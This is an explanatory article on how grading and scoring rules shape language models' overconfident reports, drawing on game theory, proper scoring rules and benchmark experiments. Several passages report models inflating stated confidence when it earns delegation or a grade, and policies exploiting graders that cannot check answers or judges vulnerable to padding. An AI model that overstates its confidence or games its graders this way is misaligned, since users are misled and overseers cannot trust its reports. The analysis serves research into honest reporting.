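# Unverifiable grading and overconfident reports from trained models

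## A model, its report and its grader

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually convey some degree of certainty in their answers, whether through a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", an "I don't know", or an unhedged sentence. People use these cues to decide what to check, but the cues often convey too much certainty. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, and each gave a specific but wrong expansion (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

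Training may partly explain overconfident reports. Developers grade a model's outputs and adjust the model to make highly graded outputs more likely, so the grades partly shape how the model expresses certainty. If the grader cannot check whether an answer is true, a confident statement may get a higher grade than an honest one. Some researchers blame how wrong answers and blanks are scored, some the grader's inability to check, and some what a model can gain from a confident statement, such as permission to carry out a task. Others doubt that a trained model resembles a strategic player closely enough for this reasoning to apply.

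In machine learning, a policy is a trained model seen as a rule that maps each input to a distribution over outputs. The grader is whatever scores those outputs. It can be a person, a program that runs tests, or a reward model, which is a second network fitted to human ratings. The report is whatever the policy outputs about its answer and its certainty, including "I don't know".

Grades affect a model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm raises the probability of outputs that scored well. Developers also compare candidate models and keep those that score better. Kalai and colleagues argue that this selection happens throughout development, including in the choice of data, architectures and algorithms, so a benchmark can shape a model even if nobody trains on it directly.

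*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) gives a toy version of the reinforcement route. It models a learner as a set of urns, one for each state of the world, filled with balls that stand for messages. Suppose one urn is for questions the policy usually gets right and another is for questions it usually gets wrong, and each starts with equal numbers of "sure" and "unsure" balls. The policy draws a ball from the urn for the question, and its message is the report. The grade determines how many extra balls of the same kind go back in. If "sure" earns the higher grade in both urns, "sure" balls come to dominate both. Nothing in the urns represents the grader or a wish to mislead anyone. Real training adjusts billions of numerical weights and is far messier, but the urns show how grades alone can produce a reporting habit.

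### Sender, receiver and equilibrium

Economists have studied a similar arrangement between people for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes the subject as situations in which each agent's best action depends on what they expect the others to do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) presents a basic version for communication, in which a better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action then determines how well both do.

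Here the policy is the sender, the grader is the receiver, the report is the message, and the grade is the receiver's action. The sender's private information is the probability that its answer is right, which the policy's outputs can reflect but the grader cannot observe. In *Signaling Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Wolitzky (2024) distinguishes games in which the message itself affects payoffs from games of cheap talk, in which it does not. Earning a university degree takes a worker years of effort, whereas typing "I'm 90% sure" takes a language model no more effort than typing "I'm 40% sure".

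A strategy is a complete plan that specifies the sender's message for each piece of private information, or the receiver's action for each message. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given some belief about what the other side does. In equilibrium, each player's choice must be optimal given that player's belief about the others, and the belief must also be correct, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) emphasise in *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions*. They add that players can acquire correct beliefs if they meet the same situation repeatedly.

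For games with messages, Wolitzky uses a refined version, perfect Bayesian equilibrium:

- Whatever the sender's private information, its message must do best against the receiver's strategy.
- After any message that the sender sometimes uses, the receiver must update by Bayes' rule and respond optimally to the resulting belief.
- After a message that the sender never uses, Bayes' rule gives no guidance, and the receiver need only respond optimally to some belief or other.

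The final condition is loose, and Wolitzky gives it as the reason why signalling games often have many equilibria.

### The running example

Suppose a policy answers a long series of questions. Half are easy, and it answers each of these correctly with probability 0.9. The other half are hard, and the probability is 0.4. Its outputs can depend on which kind of question it faces. With each answer it reports either "sure", meaning 0.9, or "unsure", meaning 0.4. An honest policy reports "sure" on the easy questions and "unsure" on the hard ones.

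The grader cannot check the answers and takes stated confidence at face value. It gives 0.9 points for "sure" and 0.4 for "unsure", which would be fair if every report were honest.

| Reporting rule | Average grade | Share of "sure" answers that are right | Share of "unsure" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.65 | 90% | 40% |
| Always "sure" | 0.90 | 65% | no such answers |
| Always "unsure" | 0.40 | no such answers | 65% |
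| Reversed ("sure" on hard questions only) | 0.65 | 40% | 90% |

Honest reporting earns an average of (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. Always saying "sure" earns 0.9, although only 65% of those answers are right. On the hard half, this policy inflates, meaning that it reports confidence higher than the probability that the answer is right.

The reversed rule gets the meaning of both reports exactly backwards, yet it earns 0.65, the same as honesty. If the policy says "sure" on a share *q* of all questions, its average grade is 0.4 + 0.5*q*, regardless of which questions those are. This grader therefore gives an honest policy no advantage over one that systematically misleads, provided both say "sure" equally often.

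The example is similar to a model in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), where an AI agent also has a high or low chance of success on each task and sends one of two confidence reports. That agent earns a fee when a user hands it the task, whereas the policy here earns a grade directly.

### What the grader can check

Let *m* be the report and let *y* equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the grader can check the answer, as with arithmetic problems that have a known solution or software patches that must pass a set of tests, it can use a score *s*(*m*, *y*) that depends on both. If the grader cannot check the answer, it has only *s*(*m*), perhaps along with surface features such as style. In this second case, called unverifiable grading, the score cannot depend on whether the answer is right, so the policy's probability of being right does not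 affect its expected score.

Whether a question can be checked depends on the grader as well as the question. A historian could verify a claim about a minor nineteenth-century official that a hurried crowdworker would have to take on trust. Grading may be unreliable even when a question has a reference answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that several popular benchmarks use language models as judges, which may occasionally mark an incorrect bluff as correct.

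Many practical cases fall in between, with only some answers checked. A grader might audit a random tenth of answers and apply *s*(*m*, *y*) to those, while the other nine tenths receive *s*(*m*). The expected score then depends on the probability of being right again, though with a small weight. Whether an answer is checked can also depend on the report. In the game that Arghal and colleagues study, the user decides whether to delegate a task based on the agent's report. If she doesn't delegate, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded. A low-confidence report can therefore prevent the check, whereas a random audit is equally likely to check any report.

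The grader performs all of these checks, but economists also study cases in which the sender supplies the proof. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) describes such cases using *M*(*s*), the set of messages available to a sender who has learned *s*. If *M*(*s*) contains only *s*, the sender has to tell the truth. If *M*(*s*) is the same large set whatever the sender has learned, nothing constrains the message, and economists call it cheap talk. Partial verifiability lies between these two cases, and there the sender can prove some things but not others. A language model that attaches a computer-checkable proof to a theorem is sending evidence of this sort. The word "sure" alone proves nothing, because the policy can say it on every question.

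### Dominance, optimum and equilibrium

When someone writes that overconfidence "pays", the claim can have quite different strengths.

The strongest case is dominance, where the report does best whatever the true answer is. Take a multiple-choice exam with four options, one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess has an expected score of 0.25 whichever option is correct and whatever the test-taker believes, while a blank scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version for right-or-wrong grading, in which abstaining never maximises the expected score under any belief about which responses are correct, and they call guessing a dominant strategy. The random guess does strictly dominate abstention, but no single fixed guess does, because always choosing option B, for example, ties with a blank when B is wrong. A standard theorem in the game theory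 notes from MIT OpenCourseWare connects dominance to the result about beliefs: a strategy is a best response to some belief if and only if no other strategy, random ones included, strictly dominates it. An error penalty, which deducts points for wrong answers, can make this result fail.

Optimality is a weaker condition than dominance, because an optimal strategy only has to be the best against one fixed grading rule, given the sender's probabilities. Suppose the grader in the running example could check answers, and gave 1 point for a right "sure", 0 for a wrong "sure" and 0.5 for any "unsure". Honest reporting would then average 0.70, compared with 0.65 for always saying "sure" and 0.50 for always saying "unsure". Honesty is optimal here, but it isn't dominant, since "unsure" scores less than "sure" whenever the answer is right. The optimum may also change if the probabilities or the score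 for "unsure" change.

Against the credulous grader, "sure" scores 0.9 whether the answer is right or wrong, so it is always the best report to give that grader. It is not dominant in the full textbook sense, because a dominant strategy must be best against everything the other player, here the grader, might do. If a grader gave 0.4 for "sure" and 0.9 for "unsure", "unsure" would be the better report.

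When the grader also adapts, equilibrium requires that the policy respond optimally to the grader and that the grader's beliefs about the policy's reports be correct. A credulous grader is not in equilibrium with either an honest policy or one that always says "sure". If the policy is honest, the grader's beliefs are correct, but the policy could score higher by switching to "sure". If the policy always says "sure", it is responding optimally, but the grader's belief that "sure" means 0.9 is false. The theory of cheap talk addresses what a grader would do after learning this.

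The three claims suit different situations. Dominance and optimum are the relevant notions when the grader does not react to the model, as with a benchmark that has a published scoring script or a reward model that stays frozen during a training run. Equilibrium analysis is more useful over a longer period, because developers rewrite rubrics and retrain reward models when they notice that confident answers are failing. The difference also limits how far results can support one another. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of their two-period game, but this neither follows from nor strengthens the dominance result for right-or-wrong exams, even though both sound like the claim that honesty is a disadvantage.

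### Honest reports and calibrated records

A report is honest if the confidence it states equals the sender's own probability. A record of many reports is calibrated if stated confidence matches accuracy over the long run. Kalai and colleagues illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster, following the statistician A. P. Dawid: among the days on which the forecast is *t*, it should rain on about a fraction *t* of them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives the usual measure of failure, the expected calibration error:

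ECE = E[ | E[*Y* | *p*] − *p* | ]

Here *p* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the running example, the honest policy has an error of 0, and the policy that always outputs "sure" has an error of |0.65 − 0.9| = 0.25.

In the running example, honesty and calibration go together because the policy's private probabilities are accurate by assumption. In general, a policy can have either one without the other. If its internal probability is 0.9 on questions that it gets right only 60% of the time, a report of 90% is honest but badly calibrated, and it is inflated even though it matches the policy's own probability. Conversely, if the policy in the example had a wider vocabulary and said "65%" on every question, it would be perfectly calibrated, but every report would differ from its own probability by 0.25, and a user would learn nothing about which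 answers to trust.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measures honesty in roughly this sense and calls it "faithful calibration". The score is 1 minus the average gap between the confidence a response's wording conveys and the model's internal confidence. In the example, always saying "sure" scores 0.75, because the gap is zero on the easy half of the questions and 0.5 on the hard half. Always saying "65%" also scores 0.75. The two policies are equally far from honest by this measure, even though always saying "sure" has a calibration error of 0.25 and always saying "65%" has none.

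Researchers do not use "honesty" and "calibration" consistently. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses "honesty" to mean a match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which is called calibration here. Kalai and colleagues also use "calibrated" to describe the probabilities a network assigns to pieces of text, which may differ from the confidence the model states.

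The two properties also require different evidence. Measuring calibration requires the true answers, at least for a sample, while measuring honesty requires the model's internal probability, which nobody can read directly. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats internal confidence as a proxy whose value depends on the estimator. Arghal and colleagues avoided this problem by telling a language model its true chance of success on each task before it reported. The model still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail, which ignorance of its own ability can't explain. However, the incentive came from a description of the game in the prompt, so the result shows how one model behaves when told about a reward. The model may behave differently if it is trained on one.

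In a second test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. When simply asked, it reported a mean confidence of 0.822 and got 0.726 of the answers right. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 0.096 to 0.192. The original gap could be sincere error, but the increase appeared only when the model could gain from reporting higher confidence.

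## First view: overconfidence comes from how answers are scored

The first view is that models are overconfident because of how their answers are scored. If a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, a model that guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty, and developers who keep the higher-scoring model keep the one that guesses. On this view, developers can fix much of the problem by changing the scores for wrong answers and for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, make the best-known case for this view in a September 2025 preprint and a revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026.

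They don't claim that scoring creates the false statements in the first place. Models begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and this stage produces falsehoods even if everything in the text is true. The proof compares writing statements with an easier task, sorting an even mix of valid statements and errors. A model that rarely writes errors can double as a good sorter, since it gives valid statements higher probability. So where nobody can sort well, the model must also write errors:

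err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are errors, err_sort is its error rate as a sorter, *V* and *E* are the sets of valid statements and errors, and *δ* is a calibration gap that pretraining tends to keep small. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could replace these errors with "I don't know", and the argument about scoring is meant to explain why it often doesn't.

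### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Suppose a grader gives every response either 1 or 0, gives 0 to every abstention, and gives 1 to at least one possible answer. The test-taker may have no idea which answer that is. Write *g*(*r*) for the grade of response *r*. With finitely many plausible responses, the proof takes two lines:

1. The sum over *r* of Pr[*g*(*r*) = 1] is at least Pr[some *r* has *g*(*r*) = 1], which equals 1.
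2. So some *r* has Pr[*g*(*r*) = 1] > 0, and its expected grade is above the 0 that an abstention gets.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so a model with web search has the same incentive to guess whenever its search finds no answer. The gain from guessing can be tiny, though. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point. The theorem shows that guessing is optimal, but not that training will reliably find and reinforce such a small advantage.

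Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to find out how common this kind of grading is. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes its tests or fails. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply containing factual errors may get 5 or 6.

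Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some other evaluations favor guessing less. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, has hundreds of evaluations, some of which list "I don't know" as the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that such evaluations have little influence because developers mostly compete on the headline scores.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy ranks OpenAI's o4-mini above the newer GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors. It got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. When the researchers told both models to guess whenever unsure, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. Its earlier, lower score came from abstaining, and its knowledge was at least as good as o4-mini's.

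### How large an error penalty should be

Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. If the answer is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive exactly when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

Call the right-hand side *t*. To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold *t*, the grader solves for the penalty and gets *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9. (Kalai and colleagues' preprint misprints the second penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

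In the running example, the policy is right with probability 0.9 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones. Its average scores are then as follows:

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Answers everything | Answers only easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.50 | 0 |

A penalty of 1 is enough to make abstaining on hard questions the better rule. At a penalty of 9, answering the easy questions has an expected score of zero, because their 0.9 probability of a correct answer is exactly the threshold for answering.

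A grader can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores *t* and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty scores above, so both schemes favour the same choices. Human examiners have long used one or the other. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams deduct points for errors, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. In machine learning, Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. They also note that some recent model reports use a "net score" of +1 for right and −1 for wrong, which puts the threshold at 50%.

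### Open rubrics

The old schemes don't specify which penalty to use for wrong answers. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, but an invented capacity limit for an elevator could kill someone. If the test doesn't state the penalty, the choice of penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher, and developers have no obvious way to decide between them. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A single model can then do well at every penalty by guessing when there is no penalty for errors and abstaining when the penalty is high. They want these rubrics added to the benchmarks people already watch, since a separate honesty test would be easy to ignore.

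*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with plainly stated penalties. In one condition, it told them to maximise the expected reward, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer. Under that rule, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 100/101, or about 99%.

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The questions are hard by design, since most had to draw a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to be included, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*. The experiment used four frontier models from early 2026 and a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and if not, it says "I don't know".

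Each cell below gives a model's average score without the method, then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, *L* = 0 | Rule unstated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
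| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers every model's score in the first column, so a developer who cares about accuracy would drop it. But it removes far more wrong answers than right ones. For GPT-5, the share of wrong answers (the first column minus the second) falls from 44% to 14%, while the share of right answers falls from 49% to 42%.

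With a penalty of 1, the method helps all four models whether or not the prompt states the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive here. At *L* = 0, the method helps slightly, and only when the prompt states the rule, but that comparison isn't quite like for like. A model told never to abstain can't use a check that ends in abstention, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of two answers.

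Kalai and colleagues also ran the stated rule at penalties of 3 and 9. They report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, so the instruction had some effect. But the effect was too small. Without the consistency method, all four models had negative scores at both penalties and would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right.

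I think the experiment is evidence about which methods developers would adopt under different scoring rules. It is much weaker evidence about how a penalty during training would affect a model's reports, because nobody retrained these models.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

An open rubric works only if the model can read the rule and apply it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with Kalai and colleagues' prompt wording on 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from four families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Mentioning abstention therefore affected the models' replies far more than raising *t*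 did.

On average, small models barely used the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate how likely they were to be right. Moon gave them the threshold and the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. Their average score was 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained more as the instructed threshold rose. The model gave its own confidence too little weight, though, since a one-point rise in confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold. This result and the partial response of the frontier models suggest that larger models follow the threshold better, although the studies used different questions and prompts.

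Training on the penalty tests the first view more directly, and the results so far are mixed. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain at two stated thresholds, but the model didn't consistently follow others. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as *t* rose, but failed a test Moon had fixed in advance. Moon also cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to it. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than an external cutoff on the model's confidence. These results give decent support to the claim that scores shape abstention, but less to the hope that one model will adjust to whatever penalty a prompt states.

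### Scoring a stated probability

Error penalties only grade the choice between answering and abstaining. If the report is a probability, the grader can use a proper scoring rule. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule as proper if reporting the true belief maximises the score the reporter expects. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines it as strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

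The standard example comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a quadratic score for yes-or-no events, and Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, credits him with showing that forecasters can't game it. The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. For a report *r* and an outcome *y* (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), it is (*r* − *y*)². If the true probability is *p*, the expected penalty is

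*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The report doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero when *r* = *p* and grows with the square of the distance between them. For a hard question from the running example, where *p* = 0.4, an honest report of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Reporting 0.9 instead gives 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. Inflating the report reduces the penalty in the 40% of cases where the answer is right, but increases it by much more in the other 60%.

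Averaged over easy and hard questions, the Brier score is 0.165 for the honest policy, 0.29 for the policy that always reports 0.9, and 0.2275 for a policy that always reports 0.65. The last policy has zero calibration error, like the honest one, but its Brier score is worse because it doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones.

Some scores that depend on the truth lack this property. If the grader used the plain distance |*r* − *y*|, the expected penalty on a hard question would be 0.4 + 0.2*r*, which is lowest at *r* = 0, and on an easy one it would be 0.9 − 0.8*r*, which is lowest at *r* = 1. The policy would do best by rounding every belief to complete certainty.

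Proper rules share a general form. For a score where higher is better, take any convex function *G* on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope *G*′, and set

*S*(*r*, *y*) = *G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*)(*y* − *r*)

If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is *G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*)(*p* − *r*). This is the height, at *p*, of the line that touches *G* at *r*. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so the score can't exceed *G*(*p*), and an honest report reaches that value. The expected loss from a false report is the gap between curve and tangent, known as the Bregman divergence:

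*d*(*p*, *r*) = *G*(*p*) − *G*(*r*) − *G*′(*r*)(*p* − *r*)

Choosing *G*(*p*) = *p*² − *p* gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and the divergence is (*p* − *r*)². Choosing *G*(*p*) = *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) gives the logarithmic score, where the reward is the log of the probability that the report assigned to what happened. Its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about 0.75 in natural logarithms for *p* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.9, and becomes infinite if the policy reports 1 on an answer that could be wrong. Both rules make honesty optimal, but the logarithmic score penalizes extreme overconfidence much more severely.

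Proper scoring rules are built from error penalties. As Moon notes, they are mixtures of scores that each test a single threshold. For the Brier score, suppose a user answers whenever the report exceeds *t*, and abstaining earns *t*. A user who answers loses *t* if the answer is wrong, and a user who abstains loses 1 − *t* if the answer is right. Averaging this loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives the Brier score. A report of 0.9 on a question with *p* = 0.4 therefore hurts the user at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, where it leads the user to answer when abstaining would have been better. A grader who doesn't know the stakes in advance can use the Brier score to cover every threshold at once, and a developer can add it to the reward in reinforcement learning.

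### Scoring written answers

Most model outputs are prose, and a paragraph contains many claims with different degrees of certainty. Lu and colleagues adapt proper scoring to this case, using student reviews of homework as their example. A language model first turns the instructors' reviews into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees, or doesn't address it. The scoring rule compares each entry with the instructor's verdict. If the review doesn't address a point, the rule treats the student as having reported the prior, which is how often that point holds across submissions. If the language model reads the texts correctly, students can't gain on average by misstating their beliefs.

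How much a reviewer gains by being honest depends on the scoring rule. The V-shaped rule, which Lu and colleagues discuss, gives 1/2 for silence. A reviewer with no information who bluffs also gets 1/2 on average, so the rule removes the reward for bluffing but doesn't penalize it. Under a strictly proper rule, the bluff would score lower on average than silence.

The simpler alternative is to ask a language model to grade the answer against a reference. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with other metrics on peer review, summarisation and question answering. The judges agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to rewrites that added no information. The rewrites tested included padding and restating every claim in its strongest form. Metrics based on mutual information, which estimate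 how much a text reveals about the reference, were much harder to manipulate. In theory, this is because rewriting a text without learning anything new about the task can't increase the information it shares with the reference. This matters for the first view because a developer might pick a judge for its agreement with people, then train a model against it that learns to exploit its vulnerability to these rewrites.

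### The need to tell right from wrong

Every rule above uses *y*, which records whether the answer is right. The error penalty can be applied only if somebody notices the error, the Brier score requires the outcome, and the methods for text require a reference. Even with a reference, a language-model judge may mark a wrong answer as right.

A small extension of the penalty formula shows how much such mistakes matter. Suppose the grader always accepts right answers but also accepts a wrong one with probability *e*. Answering then earns the point with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*e*, so it pays whenever

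*p* > (*t* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

With a penalty of 3, the intended threshold is 0.75. If the grader misses half of all errors, the real threshold falls to 0.5, and if it misses three quarters, any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. A larger penalty can compensate as long as the grader catches some errors. Penalising only audited answers relies on the same idea. If the grader catches no errors, it never applies the penalty, so no penalty will work.

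Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so tests that don't state one are closer to ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining ignores how serious an error is, and it has no category for a hedge such as "I would guess" or for a biography with one false date among fifty true ones. Some questions also depend on context that neither the prompt nor the response contains. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, even a grader with a perfect reference book could mark a wrong answer as right.

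## Second view: overconfidence comes from what the grader cannot check

On the second view, models overstate their confidence because graders can't check many of their answers. Changing the points for errors and abstentions doesn't help with those answers, so developers would need better checks or some other way to make the grade depend on whether the answer is true.

Under unverifiable grading, the score *s*(*m*) depends only on the report *m*, so the same report scores best whether the probability *p* of being right is 0.99 or 0.01. A grader can redesign *s* to favour "unsure" over "sure", add random bonuses or steepen the scale. These changes may alter which report scores best, but none makes the best report depend on *p*.

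A constant score is a partial exception. If every report earns the same score, an honest report does as well as any other, so the rule is proper, though not strictly proper. It removes the reward for inflated confidence but doesn't reward honesty. A policy that already reports honestly could stay honest under this rule, but the grades wouldn't correct an overconfident one.

### Cheap talk with partly shared interests

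A grader who adapts might do better than any fixed formula. Sobel and Crawford studied a receiver who knows what the sender stands to gain and responds optimally to each message. *Confidence and Competence in Communication* (Kawamura, 2013) sets out the version that economists use most. The sender knows a number *p* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message that has no direct effect on either side's loss. The receiver then chooses an action *a*. The receiver loses (*a* − *p*)² and the sender loses (*a* − *p* − *b*)², where *b* is the sender's bias.

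Here, *p* is the probability that an answer is right and *a* is the credence the grader gives it. The bias *b* measures the conflict of interest. With *b* = 0.1, a sender whose answer is 50% likely to be right wants the grader to give it 60% credence, but would not want 90%.

The sender will not report its exact numbers honestly here, because if the grader believed every number, the sender would add 0.1 to each. A grader who knew this would subtract 0.1, the sender would then add more, and the claims would rise until they reached the top of the scale.

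There is always an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, where the sender sends random messages and the grader ignores them and sets *a* = 0.5. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the messages don't affect the grader's choice and contain no information the grader could use. This holds for any *b*, so babbling is an equilibrium even when the players have identical interests.

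When the bias is small, the players can also communicate coarsely. Let *b* = 0.1, and suppose the sender says "low" when *p* is below some cutoff *x* and "high" when it is above. The grader responds to each message with the average of the matching interval, which is *x*/2 for "low" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "high". A sender exactly at the cutoff must find the two equally good, so its ideal action, *x* + 0.1, has to lie halfway between them:

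*x* + 0.1 = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = 0.3

The grader's credence is then 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender at *p* = 0.29 would like a credence of 0.39, but it can only choose between these two. Since 0.15 is slightly closer, it truthfully says "low". Coarse messages are credible where exact ones aren't because the sender can't exaggerate by a small amount.

In this version of the model, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, so the higher messages are vaguer. A bias of *b* = 0.1 allows at most two messages, a bias of 0.05 allows three, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or above, only babbling is possible. At *b* = 0.1, even two messages cut the grader's average squared error from 0.083 under babbling to 0.031.

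Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium of their general model has this partitioned form. Under further assumptions, both players expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and the receiver does better as their interests converge. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that partition equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

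The effects of a sincere overestimate and an incentive to inflate don't simply add up. In Kawamura's model, the sender may overrate the quality of his own information, and the receiver knows it. If their interests otherwise coincide, the receiver discounts the sender's messages, the sender exaggerates in both directions to compensate, and extreme messages become less informative than moderate ones. But if the sender also has a moderate upward bias, slight overconfidence lets more information through, because it makes a sender with bad news want the receiver to take a lower action, which works against the bias.

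### When the sender's payoff is the grade

Coarse talk works because senders with different probabilities of being right want different actions, but senders who want only a high grade all want the same one. If one message earned a higher grade than another, every sender would choose it, whatever the sender's probability of being right, and the other would go unused. So all messages in use must earn the same grade.

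The running example has only two kinds of question, so equal grades mean that every message leaves the grader with the same estimate, 0.65. No information gets through. A grader can arrive at this point one small adjustment at a time. Suppose the policy starts out honest and then begins to say "sure" on a share *h* of the hard questions. The proportion of "sure" answers that are right becomes

(0.9 + 0.4*h*) / (1 + *h*)

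The share of "sure" answers that are right falls from 0.9 at *h* = 0 to 0.73 at *h* = 0.5 and 0.65 at *h* = 1, while the share for "unsure" answers stays at 0.4. A grader whose estimates are always up to date therefore still gives "sure" answers higher grades at every stage, and those grades keep pushing the policy toward "sure". Once the policy has stopped saying "unsure", Bayes' rule no longer determines how the grader should interpret it. If the grader still takes it to mean a 0.4 chance of being right, the policy has no reason to start using it again.

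The next table compares this outcome with the two earlier ones. The last column gives the Brier penalty for the grader's own estimates, where lower is better.

| Policy and grader | Average grade | Grader's estimate on hard questions | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy, credulous grader | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.165 |
| Always "sure", credulous grader | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.290 |
| Always "sure", adapted grader | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.2275 |

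By adapting, the grader recovers exactly half of the accuracy it lost by being credulous, but not the rest, because it no longer has information about which questions were hard. A user who relies only on answers at least 70% likely to be right would use the easy half under honest reporting, every answer if the user is credulous, and none once the user adapts. The policy gains nothing either, since its average grade is back to 0.65.

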